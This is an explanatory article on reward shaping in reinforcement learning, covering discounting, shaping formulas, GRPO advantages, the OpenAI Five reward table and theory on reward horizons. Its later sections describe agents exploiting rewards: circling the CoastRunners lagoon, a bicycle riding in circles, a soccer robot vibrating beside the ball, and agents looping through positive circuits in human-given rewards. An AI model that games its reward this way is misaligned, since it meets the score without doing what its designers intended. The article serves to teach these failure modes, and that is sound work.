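# Reward shaping with many additive terms in reinforcement learning, and how agents exploit it

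## Rewards, returns and shaping terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way, and since 2022 they have also used the method at scale on large language models. The designer decides what earns a reward. Rewarding only the final goal is simple, but an agent that never reaches the goal by chance learns nothing from that reward. A common remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards for signs of progress, such as moving closer to a target, staying upright or setting out an answer in the right format. The agent then maximises the sum of all these rewards, which may be highest for behaviour the designer did not want.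 Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that each added component gives the agent one more thing to exploit.

### A robot in a corridor

As an example, a robot moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5 from left to right. It starts in cell 0, and its goal is to reach cell 5. At each step, the robot observes its *state*, which is the number of its cell, and chooses an *action*, which is to move one cell left or right. If it moves left from cell 0, it hits the wall and stays where it is. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, such as always going right or tossing a coin in every cell. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and here it ends when the robot enters cell 5. The *task reward*, which expresses the goal, is 1 for the move into cell 5 and 0 for every other move.

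The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the first move, R₂ the reward for the second, and so on. Let γ be 0.9. A robot that always goes right collects its single reward on the fifth move, so its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If it wastes two moves, the return falls to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Discounting therefore gives faster routes a higher return, although the task reward has no term for time.

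A *value function* V(s) gives the expected return from state s onwards for an agent that follows a particular policy. Under "always go right", cell 4 has a value of 1, cell 3 a value of 0.9 and cell 2 a value of 0.81. The function Q(s, a) gives the expected return for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In cell 3, Q is 0.9 for going right and 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, for going left. A policy is optimal when no other policy achieves a higher value in any state. An agent with the correct values could pick the better action in each cell, but at first it doesn't have them and must estimate them from the rewards it collects.

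That is hard when the reward is *sparse*, meaning zero on almost every step. A robot that moves at random needs 30 moves on average to reach cell 5, and would need 2,550 to reach cell 50. Until it reaches the goal, every move earns 0, so the rewards don't show that right is better than left. A *dense* reward, such as a bonus for every move to the right, gives information on most steps. Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two. Sparse rewards are simple to specify and leave room for solutions that nobody foresaw. Their example is "Move 37", a famous play by the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward did not prescribe how to play. Dense rewards guide the agent more closely, but they take expertise to design, and an agent may learn to produce the signs of progress without making real progress.

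### From animal training to robots

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, it first appeared in print in 1951, in *How to Teach Animals*, an article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner explained how to make a dog hold its head high: sight a horizontal line on the wall, give food whenever the head rises above it, then choose a higher line, so that the dog no longer gets food for the old height. Reinforcement-learning researchers often use the word more narrowly, for methods that merge an extra signal with the environment's own reward, as Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The difference matters because Skinner's trainer stops rewarding early approximations, while a fixed extra reward continues to reward them. In an early use in robotics, Matarić's *Interaction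 and Intelligent Behavior* (1994), up to four mobile robots learned to collect pucks and carry them home. Matarić rewarded several events, such as grasping a puck, and added "progress estimators", one of which rewarded a robot with a puck for getting nearer to home and penalised it for moving away. Each kind of reward was tested in twenty 15-minute trials. Robots with a single reward for delivering a puck learned at most a third of the correct policy, which Matarić had worked out by hand. Robots rewarded for several events learned at least half, and those that also had progress estimators learned at least two thirds. The added rewards may not account for all of either gain, because the single-reward robots ran a different learning algorithm, and the progress estimators also cut short any behaviour that was making no progress, which pushed the robots to try others.

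### The shaped reward

Designers who add many such terms usually add them as a weighted sum:

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + Σ w_i f_i(s, a, s')

The agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s'. R is the task reward for that move. Each f_i is a *shaping term*, a rule that assigns a number to the move, such as 1 if the robot went right and 0 if it did not. The weight w_i sets how much one unit of that term counts relative to one unit of task reward. A penalty is a term with a negative value. Σ adds up the weighted terms, and adding R to that sum gives the *shaped reward* R', on which the agent trains.

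The return is a sum of rewards, so it can be split into the same terms as the reward. If G is the return from the task reward and G_i is the discounted total of the i-th shaping term, the agent maximises the expected value of G + Σ w_i G_i. It gains exactly as much by raising w_i G_i by 0.1 as by raising G by 0.1. Multiplying the whole shaped reward by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies, a fact that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe as familiar from utility theory. Changing only one weight can change the ranking, but it may not in practice. Matarić tried different weights on the puck-collecting rewards and found learning neither faster nor more stable, which Matarić attributes to subgoals that did not depend on one another.

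### Splitting a reward and adding to it

"Decomposition" can refer to two different operations on a reward. One is to split an existing reward into parts whose sum stays the same. Suppose the corridor's task reward were 1 for arriving, minus 0.01 for each move. The designer could record the arrival reward and the movement penalty in separate columns to help work out why a robot behaves as it does. The total for every move would be unchanged, and so would the best policy. Multi-objective reinforcement learning goes further and keeps the parts separate. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues explain in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the reward in this field is a list of numbers, each measuring performance on a different objective.

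The other operation adds new terms, as in the formula for R'. This changes the total for at least some moves, which may change the best policy.

The two are easy to confuse when a designer breaks a goal into subgoals. Suppose the robot earns 0.2 the first time it enters each of cells 1 to 5, instead of 1 at the end. A successful run still earns 1 before discounting, but a run that reaches cell 3 and turns back now earns 0.6 instead of nothing. This is an addition, not a division of the old reward, because it changes the sum for every unsuccessful run that leaves cell 0. Reweighting a split reward also changes the sum, because doubling one part is the same as adding that part a second time.

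### How policy-gradient training uses the reward

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. After the agent runs a batch of episodes, the algorithm makes actions that led to better results than expected more probable and actions that led to worse results less probable. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better than expected an action is. For a robot in cell 3 that otherwise always goes right, a move to the left has an advantage of about −0.17. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used policy-gradient methods, also trains an estimator of V and limits how far one round of updates can shift the policy.

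Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), common in work on language models, does not use an estimate of V. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. In Yang and colleagues' description of this setting, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds one token (a word or part of one), and an episode is a complete answer. The reward typically arrives only at the end, and γ is commonly 1.

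In their standard form, both methods use only the total R', without separating the terms that produced it. Under GRPO, this can give a small term a large influence. Suppose four sampled answers are all wrong, and two of them earn 0.1 for correct formatting. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the formatted answers get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. A formatting reward of 0.01 would produce the same advantages. When every answer in a group fails the task, the format term alone determines the update, almost regardless of its weight.

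### Two kinds of failure

A shaped reward may have a different best policy from the task reward. This can happen in the original corridor if the robot also gets a bonus of w for every move to the right. From cell 4 the robot can finish, which earns 1 + w, or it can pace between cells 3 and 4 for ever. Pacing earns w on every second move, with a discounted total of wγ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74w. If w is 0.1, finishing is worth 1.1 and pacing 0.47, so the best policy still reaches the goal. If w is 0.5, finishing is worth 1.5 and pacing 2.37, so the best policy never enters cell 5. Pacing becomes better than finishing when w exceeds about 0.27.

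Without discounting, even a very large reward at the goal may not stop an agent from collecting shaping bonuses forever. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives a similar chain of states in which each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each move in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. The agent therefore gains 1 from each pair of moves and can repeat the pair without limit. A better learning algorithm will find this unwanted policy more reliably, so the reward itself has to change. Potential-based shaping, which bases the bonus on changes in a number assigned to each state, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

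In the other kind of failure, the best policy is unchanged, but the learner never finds it. Suppose we remove the bonus, let the robot stand still, and subtract 0.05 from its reward for every move to save energy. Going straight to the goal still has the highest return, about 0.45 compared with 0 for standing still, so the shaped reward ranks the policies correctly. But until the robot first reaches cell 5, every move has earned a negative reward, while standing still has earned 0. A learner that follows these rewards moves less and less, so its exploration becomes less likely to reach the goal.

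The robot fails to reach the goal in both cases, so the two failures look the same. To help tell them apart, the designer can steer the robot to the goal by hand and compare the shaped return of that run with the return of the learned behaviour. With the bonus of 0.5, the direct run from cell 0 scores 2.70, while walking to cell 4 and pacing there scores 3.27, so the reward favours the wrong behaviour. With the energy charge, the direct run scores 0.45 and the learned behaviour scores 0, so the robot has missed a better behaviour. The reward could still be faulty in the second case, because a behaviour that neither the designer nor the robot has tried might score higher than the direct run.

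## Why many small rewards can speed up learning

Designers accept these risks because a sparse reward makes it hard for the agent to find the goal at all (*exploration*) and to work out which actions earned the reward (*credit assignment*). A robot that wanders to the end of the 50-cell corridor has only one reward to judge thousands of moves by. Added rewards can help with exploration by giving the agent something to learn from before its first success, and with credit assignment because they can come soon after the actions that earn them.

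### Five subtasks in a row

Suppose a robot must open a drawer, take out a key, unlock a door, open the door and drive through. It can attempt each subtask only after completing the one before. An untrained robot succeeds at each subtask once in ten tries, and any failure ends the episode. The chance of completing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the robot gets a reward only for completing all five, it needs about 100,000 episodes on average to get its first reward.

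Now suppose that the robot gets a reward for each subtask, and that it performs a subtask perfectly once it has earned that reward. It needs about ten episodes to learn to open the drawer, another ten to learn to take the key, and about 50 for the whole task. With n subtasks and a success rate of p on each, the robot needs an average of 1/pⁿ episodes without the added rewards and about n/p with them. The waiting times add up because the robot can learn one subtask at a time, instead of having to succeed at all of them in one episode, where the chances multiply.

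Real tasks depart from these assumptions. A robot needs more than one reward to master a skill. If it needed 100 rewards for each subtask, the total could rise to 5,000 episodes, still far below 100,000. The gain also shrinks quickly when subtasks are easier. At a success rate of one half, the first full success takes 32 episodes on average, and learning one subtask at a time takes about 10. The designer must also choose the right subtasks. If the robot could push the door open, it would learn an unnecessary detour from the rewards for the drawer and the key. The robot has to retain each skill while it learns the next, which neural networks often fail to do. And the designer must reward each subtask only once per episode, or the robot might go on opening and closing the drawer.

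### Rewarding the right moves at the right time

Frequent rewards are not enough by themselves to speed up learning. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) built a small map with 101 possible moves, three of which reached the exit and earned a reward. They blocked up to four of the unrewarded moves, which raised the share of moves that were rewarded. An agent that explored at random for 200,000 steps reached the exit less often as this share rose, because the blocked moves had helped it get there.

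Molinghen and Lenaerts's main experiment used a grid world in which team members must block laser beams for one another to reach the exits. In the original task, crossing a laser earns nothing. They added a reward for the first time each agent crossed each laser, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, and trained the team 30 times. The agents learned a good policy much faster than without the added reward. When the same reward came one to four steps late, the resulting policy was worse the longer the delay. The number of rewards was the same in every version, so the differences suggest that the delay hurt credit assignment, the process of working out which actions earned a reward. MASER and HAVEN, two algorithms designed to find subgoals by themselves, did no better than a standard one on a similar map where crossings earned nothing, so on that map they could not replace the designer's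 knowledge of which moves mattered.

Most language model training also assigns credit crudely. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all current methods judge each token by the return of the full answer. A correct step in a wrong answer therefore gets the same blame as the mistake that made the answer wrong. This is one reason researchers have tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning.

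### How far ahead the agent must look

Laud and DeJong's *reward horizon* is the number of steps an agent must look ahead to choose well. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) defines it as the smallest H for which an action that looks nearly optimal from the next H rewards is also, with high probability, nearly optimal for the whole task. In the original six-cell corridor, every sequence of four moves from cell 0 earns nothing, so the reward horizon is 5. If the goal were at cell 50, the horizon would be 50. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for each move to the right cuts the six-cell corridor's horizon to 1, because the better action now earns more immediately.

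Laud proved a bound on the number of episodes that a simple learning algorithm needs. The bound can grow exponentially with the reward horizon, but it depends only on the states that a good policy visits, not on the total number of states. The proof assumes that the agent can restart from its initial states and that rewards have a known maximum size. Laud then tested the idea with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates Q(s, a), on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner, and one move in five went in a random direction. Laud designed added rewards that gave accurate guidance only after H moves, for values of H from 1 to 198, and averaged 100 training runs for each. From 1 to 10, each increase in H slowed learning. At 198, the agent learned barely faster than one without added rewards. Increases in H slowed learning less beyond 100,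 where Laud's design also gave a larger reward for reaching the end of a stretch.

Laud also identified an ideal shaping reward, the *opportunity value*, which is roughly how much better the agent's new state is than its old one. It reduces the reward horizon to 1 without changing which policy is best. But calculating it exactly requires the optimal value of every state, and an agent given those values would have little left to learn, so in practice designers have to work with estimates.

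Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure difficulty differently. They start from a simple procedure for choosing the first action:

1. Try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends, and repeat this m times.
3. Average the returns for each sequence, and keep the first action of the best one.

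The procedure then fixes that action and moves on to the next step. For episodes of T steps with A possible actions, it uses T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience in total, or T² × Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m. The *effective horizon* is the smallest H for which the procedure finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

In the earlier example, suppose each of the five subtasks is to choose the one right action out of ten, and a wrong choice rules out any later reward. If only the full sequence is rewarded, a random continuation after the right first action succeeds once in 10,000 times. The procedure must therefore try each of the ten first actions about 10,000 times, and the effective horizon is about 1 + 4 = 5. If each right action instead gives a reward of 1, the procedure needs to try each first action only once, because the right one earns at least 1 and the others earn 0. The effective horizon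 is then 1.

On the measure of Laidlaw and colleagues, the horizon remains 1 even if the agent receives the whole sum at the end of the episode, as they show for a similar example. On Laud's measure, the same delay would return the horizon to 5. The measures differ because the procedure of Laidlaw and colleagues tests one decision at a time and averages out what happens afterwards. A neural network that learns from whole episodes has to adjust many decisions at once, and the laser experiment shows that even a short delay can hurt its learning. Still, the example explains why partial credit can help even when it arrives only at the end, because it separates a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one.

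Laidlaw and colleagues worked out every state and reward in 155 deterministic environments, mostly shortened Atari games and levels from other benchmarks, and trained PPO for five million steps in each. In 104 of them, the action with the highest average return under random play was always optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. Among the environments that PPO solved, the amount of experience it needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount predicted from the effective horizon, compared with 0.24 for a worst-case formula.

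The evidence on shaping itself is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of 33 small grid worlds and compared the change in required experience predicted by the effective horizon with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, an algorithm that estimates Q with a neural network. An older measure did better for DQN, at 0.70. The effective horizon's predictions had a median error of a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Formulas that ignore rewards, and so predict no change from shaping, had smaller median errors of 1.3 and 1.9. This means shaping typically changed the experience PPO needed by no more than about 30%. The theory also covers only deterministic environments with a fixed list of actions, and it leaves out generalisation, the ability to apply what works in one state to similar states.

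### Skipping parts of the search

An agent can explore without hints from the designer by giving itself a bonus for trying rarely used actions, but in the worst case it must visit every state at least once. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) calculated how much of this search the agent can avoid by using a designer's rough knowledge. They assume that the designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's optimal value V*(s), and that V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for some known factor β. βṼ(s) is therefore an upper bound on the total reward the agent can expect from that state.

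Their algorithm uses the estimate to shrink the exploration bonus where Ṽ is small and to lower any learned value that exceeds the ceiling. When the ceiling for an action is clearly below what the agent can earn elsewhere, the agent soon stops taking that action and stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions. Gupta and colleagues bound the agent's *regret*, its total shortfall in return during training compared with the best policy. The main term of the bound grows with the square root of the number of states left after this pruning, rather than of the total number of states.

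In their simulations, the gain was large for an agent that started in the middle of a double corridor with a goal at only one end, because the estimate let it ignore the other half. The gain was much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration led towards the goal anyway. The estimates were the true optimal values multiplied by random factors, so the simulations show how much good estimates help once a designer has them. The algorithm does not add Ṽ to the reward, so the proof does not directly apply to a weighted sum such as R', although a reward for progress can steer an agent away from useless areas for the same reason.

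### One value function for each reward

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues split a reward into parts and trained a separate value function on each. To choose an action, the agent adds up the values from all the parts. Each part is simpler than the whole. For example, the full screen in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man has about 10⁷⁷ possible states, but the value of going to one particular place depends on only about 1,000.

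However, adding up the best values of the parts does not give the exact value of the whole game. The best values for a pellet on the left and a pellet on the right assume that the agent will go left and right respectively, but it cannot do both. The sum is exact if every part estimates the return under random play. In a small test with five fruits to collect on a 10 by 10 grid, the random-play version worked best and clearly beat a DQN agent with the same network.

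For Ms. Pac-Man, van Seijen and colleagues first added a 1,000-point penalty for touching a ghost, then gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own part of the reward. Their agent scored 25,304 points from the normal start and 23,770 when started from random positions in human games. They cite human scores of 15,693 and 15,375. A3C, a policy-gradient method that learned from similarly prepared screens, scored 2,423 and 589, although it trained on about five times as many frames.

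Splitting the reward does not explain the whole difference. Van Seijen and colleagues also gave the agent a way to learn routes to each place on the map, and it did very badly without exploration bonuses. How the agent combined the parts mattered too. An early version reached about 10,000 points and then got worse, because the ghost penalties outweighed the pellets when only a few were left, and the agent had trouble finishing levels. The team solved this by rescaling the point-scoring parts and giving the ghosts a smaller weight.

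### The reward of OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. A full game takes about 20,000 steps, so a reward given only for winning comes very late. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a reward function that gives reward for a win and for 20 other events. Members of the project team chose the terms at the start from their knowledge of the game and later made only small changes.

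| Event | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 5 | Team |
| Change in health of the ancient, the building whose loss ends the game | 5 × fraction of full health | Team |
| Barracks | 6 | Team |
| Towers, tiers 1 to 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5 and 2.25 | Team |
| Shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking "mega creeps", a stronger kind of troop | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Team |
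| Death of the courier, which carries items | −2 | Team |
| Hero's own death | −1 | Hero |
| Experience gained | 0.002 per point | Hero |
| Gold gained | 0.006 per unit | Hero |
| Gold spent | 0.0006 per unit | Hero |
| Change in health | 2 × fraction of maximum | Hero |
| Change in mana, the energy for spells | 0.75 × fraction of maximum | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Last hit, the blow that kills a unit | −0.16 | Hero |
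| Deny, killing a friendly unit before the enemy can | 0.15 | Hero |
| Staying in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | Hero |

The negative weights for killing a hero and for last hits correct for double counting, because both events also bring gold and experience. Berner and colleagues also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so that one team's gain was the other's loss. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks was therefore worth about 1.3 instead of 6, while a win was still worth 5.

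The third adjustment, "team spirit", addressed credit assignment within the team. Each hero received (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average, so it learned only from its own rewards when τ was 0 and shared equally with the other four when τ was 1. The designers wanted full sharing by the end of training, but found that a lower τ early on gave each hero a clearer signal about its own skills.

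In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained an agent on wins and losses alone. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, reaching a skill rating of 155 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the hand-written program about 100. It needed much more experience than the agent with the full reward and played worse early in the game.

The comparison changed the discounting as well as the reward. The agent with the full reward discounted the future over about three minutes, so a win ten minutes away counted for about 4% of its nominal value. The win-or-lose agent discounted over an hour. The experiment shows that the added terms were not essential for competent play, but it does not show how much of the difference in speed they caused. The version that beat the champions had a rating of 254, but it also had far more training, so the gap between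 155 and 254 does not measure the effect of the reward.

The small rewards in a list like this can add up to more than the reward for winning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) describes a strategy-game agent with a similar reward, which gives 10 for a win, 4 for each combat unit produced and 1 for each valid attack, so producing three combat units adds more reward than winning.

### When added rewards gain little

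The benefit of a more detailed reward depends largely on how often the agent already succeeds. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video-generating model to solve puzzles by drawing the solution frame by frame. The model solved 66.1% of mazes before reinforcement learning, 72.9% after training with a reward for success alone, and 72.2% after training with a more detailed reward. On FlowFree, a puzzle in which the player joins coloured dots with paths that must not cross, it started at 2.4%. Training with the success-only reward brought it to 2.5%, while a weighted sum of four terms, including rewards for keeping the dots in place and filling the grid, brought it to 7.9%.

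The training method, a form of GRPO, explains much of this contrast, because the model learns nothing from a group of samples with equal rewards. With a success-only reward and a success rate of 2.4%, all eight samples in a group would fail 82% of the time. At a success rate of 66.1%, all eight would get the same result less than 4% of the time. The detailed maze reward multiplied a score for reaching the goal by a score for avoiding walls, so the maze result does not test a sum of terms.

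Added rewards may also speed up learning without improving the final result. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. One version received a reward of 100 for reaching the target and −1 for each step. Another also received rewards that depended on the direction and size of each turn. The first version learned more slowly, but across five runs it reached the same performance as the second by the end of training.

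The benefit of partial credit can differ between models on the same task. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) compares two rewards for putting the pieces of a document back in order, one that gives partial credit and one that gives credit only for a perfect answer. On a test of long-text skills, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did about equally well with either. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did much worse without partial credit, possibly because perfect answers were too rare for stable training.

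In some tasks, the agent needs more than the final result to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that standard algorithms could not learn to play fighting games well from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The researchers therefore designed a dense reward under which the player more likely to win also has the higher expected reward. This condition limits how agents can exploit the reward, but a designer cannot easily check it for every pair of players.

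Some rewards already give all the guidance shaping could provide. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) considers an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If no potential-based shaping term would improve this agent's return, its policy is already optimal. This holds only when the agent's record of the situation contains everything that affects the reward.

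A dense reward can make learning easier but also change which action is best. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses a number u and should match a target u_R. Its return falls with the square of its distance from the target and with the square of u, which represents effort. The slope of this return guides the agent from any starting point, and on average the agent approaches the action with the highest return exponentially fast. But that action is g/(α + g) × u_R, where g is the weight on distance and α the weight on effort. If α is one ninth of g, the agent quickly learns to choose a number 10% below the target.

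## Bonuses that can be collected over and over

A shaping term can also replace the goal if the agent can earn the same bonus again and again. The robot in the earlier corridor did this by pacing next to the goal, collecting a bonus on every second move. Its loop was a *positive reward cycle*, a sequence of moves that returns to its starting state and earns a positive total reward after discounting. Such a cycle does no harm if reaching the goal is worth more to the agent than repeating the cycle forever, which depends on the size of the rewards and the discount factor.

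### When repeating beats finishing

Suppose one trip round the cycle takes n moves and earns a discounted total of C. The next trip starts n moves later, so it is worth γⁿC, and the one after that γ²ⁿC. Repeating the cycle for ever is worth

C + γⁿC + γ²ⁿC + … = C/(1 − γⁿ)

The agent does better by repeating the cycle than by finishing if this sum exceeds the return from going to the goal, including any bonuses on the way. When γ is close to 1, the sum is roughly the cycle's average reward per move divided by 1 − γ. The sum therefore grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the return from a short walk to the goal hardly changes.

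The effect appears in Klassen's chain of states once we add a discount factor γ. A move forward gives 2 (a bonus of 3 minus a penalty of 1), a move back gives −1, and reaching the goal adds 100 and ends the episode. If the goal is five moves away, stepping forward and back forever has a discounted return of (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²), and walking to the goal has a discounted return of 2(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) + 100γ⁴.

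| Discount factor γ | Stepping forward and back for ever | Walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 51 | 106 |
| 0.999 | 501 | 110 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 110 |

The best policy switches from reaching the goal to repeating the cycle at a discount factor γ of about 0.995. A designer who raises γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the agent plan further ahead would therefore make a previously harmless cycle the best policy, without changing any reward. To prevent this at 0.999, the designer would have to raise the goal reward from 100 to about 500.

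A time limit makes every return finite, but it doesn't remove the incentive to delay. If the episode ends after 1,000 moves and γ is 1, the agent can make 497 round trips and then walk to the goal, for a return of 607 instead of 110. Cutting the bonus to 2 or less would remove the incentive here, because the move penalties in a round trip add up to 2. Without a penalty on every move, however, any bonus for moving forward creates a positive cycle unless moving back is penalized.

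### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

The best-known case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a target 1,000 metres away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm explain that in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for progress towards the target but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

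On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, the agent gets about 100 metres closer to a distant target during one half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, ten laps would have earned as much as riding straight to the target, and the agent could have kept circling to earn more.

Later accounts of the bicycle differ from this one. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, attributes the problem to a reward for balancing, which the agent could keep collecting while it avoided the risk of turning towards the goal. That fault would need a different repair, because a penalty for moving away from the target would not remove a reward for staying upright. What Randløv and Alstrøm wrote supports the explanation based on one-sided rewards for progress.

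A cycle can also be very short. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells a case from Ng, Harada and Russell in which a soccer-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. Even a tiny bonus adds up at that speed. If a touch earned 0.01 and a goal earned 1, a robot that touched the ball ten times a second would earn a goal's worth of reward every ten seconds. The retellings give no reward sizes or numbers of training runs, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

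In the third case, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players normally try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

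DeepMind (2020) classes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The targets help guide a player along the course, but nobody added their points to a reward for finishing. OpenAI's researchers trained on the game's own score because they assumed it would reflect the aim of winning the race. A reward cycle can therefore occur in a score the designer adopts as well as in one the designer builds.

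### People who reward by hand create cycles too

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going round in circles. But experiments with human trainers have found that the rewards people give usually contain positive cycles too, meaning that an agent can gain reward overall by repeating the same sequence of actions.

One reason is that people give more rewards than punishments. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake. They could give the robot any reward from −1 to 1 at any time, and it learned from these rewards with Q-learning. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so its improvement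 doesn't explain the bias. Some trainers said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped punishing the robot because it didn't react immediately.

All but one of the 18 trainers successfully taught the task, and a low discount factor of 0.75 may have helped. A cycle with an average reward of 0.5 per move, repeated forever, is worth only about 2 at that discount factor, compared with about 50 at 0.99.

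Knox and Stone named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They noticed that earlier researchers who trained agents on human rewards had mostly chosen discount factors between 0 and 0.9, while those who programmed the reward rarely went below 0.9. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014) reports their full set of experiments on whether positive circuits could explain the preference for lower discount factors with human rewards.

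Knox and Stone first took 19 models of human reward, each learned from one person who had trained an agent on the "mountain car" task, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb one. They kept each model fixed and trained new agents on it with different discount factors (γ). With γ at 1, the agents trained on all 19 models failed to reach the top before the episode was cut off at 400 steps, which was the worst possible result. With γ at 0.99, the agents failed on 18 of the 19. Yet for every model, the agent with γ at 1 collected more predicted human reward per episode than the one with γ at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failed agents, and all five were repeating a circuit.

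These trainers had originally taught an agent that was trained to maximize only its next reward, and they might have given different rewards to an agent that also counted later ones. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained an agent live, with one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. The agent had to find its way through a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Success became rarer as the discount factor rose. Some trainers adapted, and most of those with a discount factor of 0.99 or more gave mainly negative rewards. But 35 of the 42 people (83%) still left the agent with at least one positive circuit, including half of those who gave mainly negative rewards.

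Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. A reward can be an incentive that the learner tries to collect, or a message that the last action was correct. A learner that treats rewards as messages can receive any number of them without seeking more, but a reinforcement-learning agent treats them as incentives and tries to collect as many as it can.

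To find out how people use rewards, Ho and colleagues asked 39 online participants to help train 24 virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog made one move, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). The 24 moves covered every possible step on the grid, so Ho and colleagues could add up what a dog would receive on any route. They also asked participants whether a dog would welcome various mixtures of scolding and praise. Judged by their answers, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one positive cycle, a route that brings a dog back to where it started with a net reward.

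One such cycle led along most of the path, down through the garden and back to the start. Its six moves earned an average total of +1.20, because the rewards for following the path and leaving the garden outweighed the punishments for being in it. Participants created cycles by rewarding correct moves that a dog could repeat, not by being generous overall, since their average response across all moves was close to zero. About two fifths of the participants rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could collect rewards by walking back and forth.

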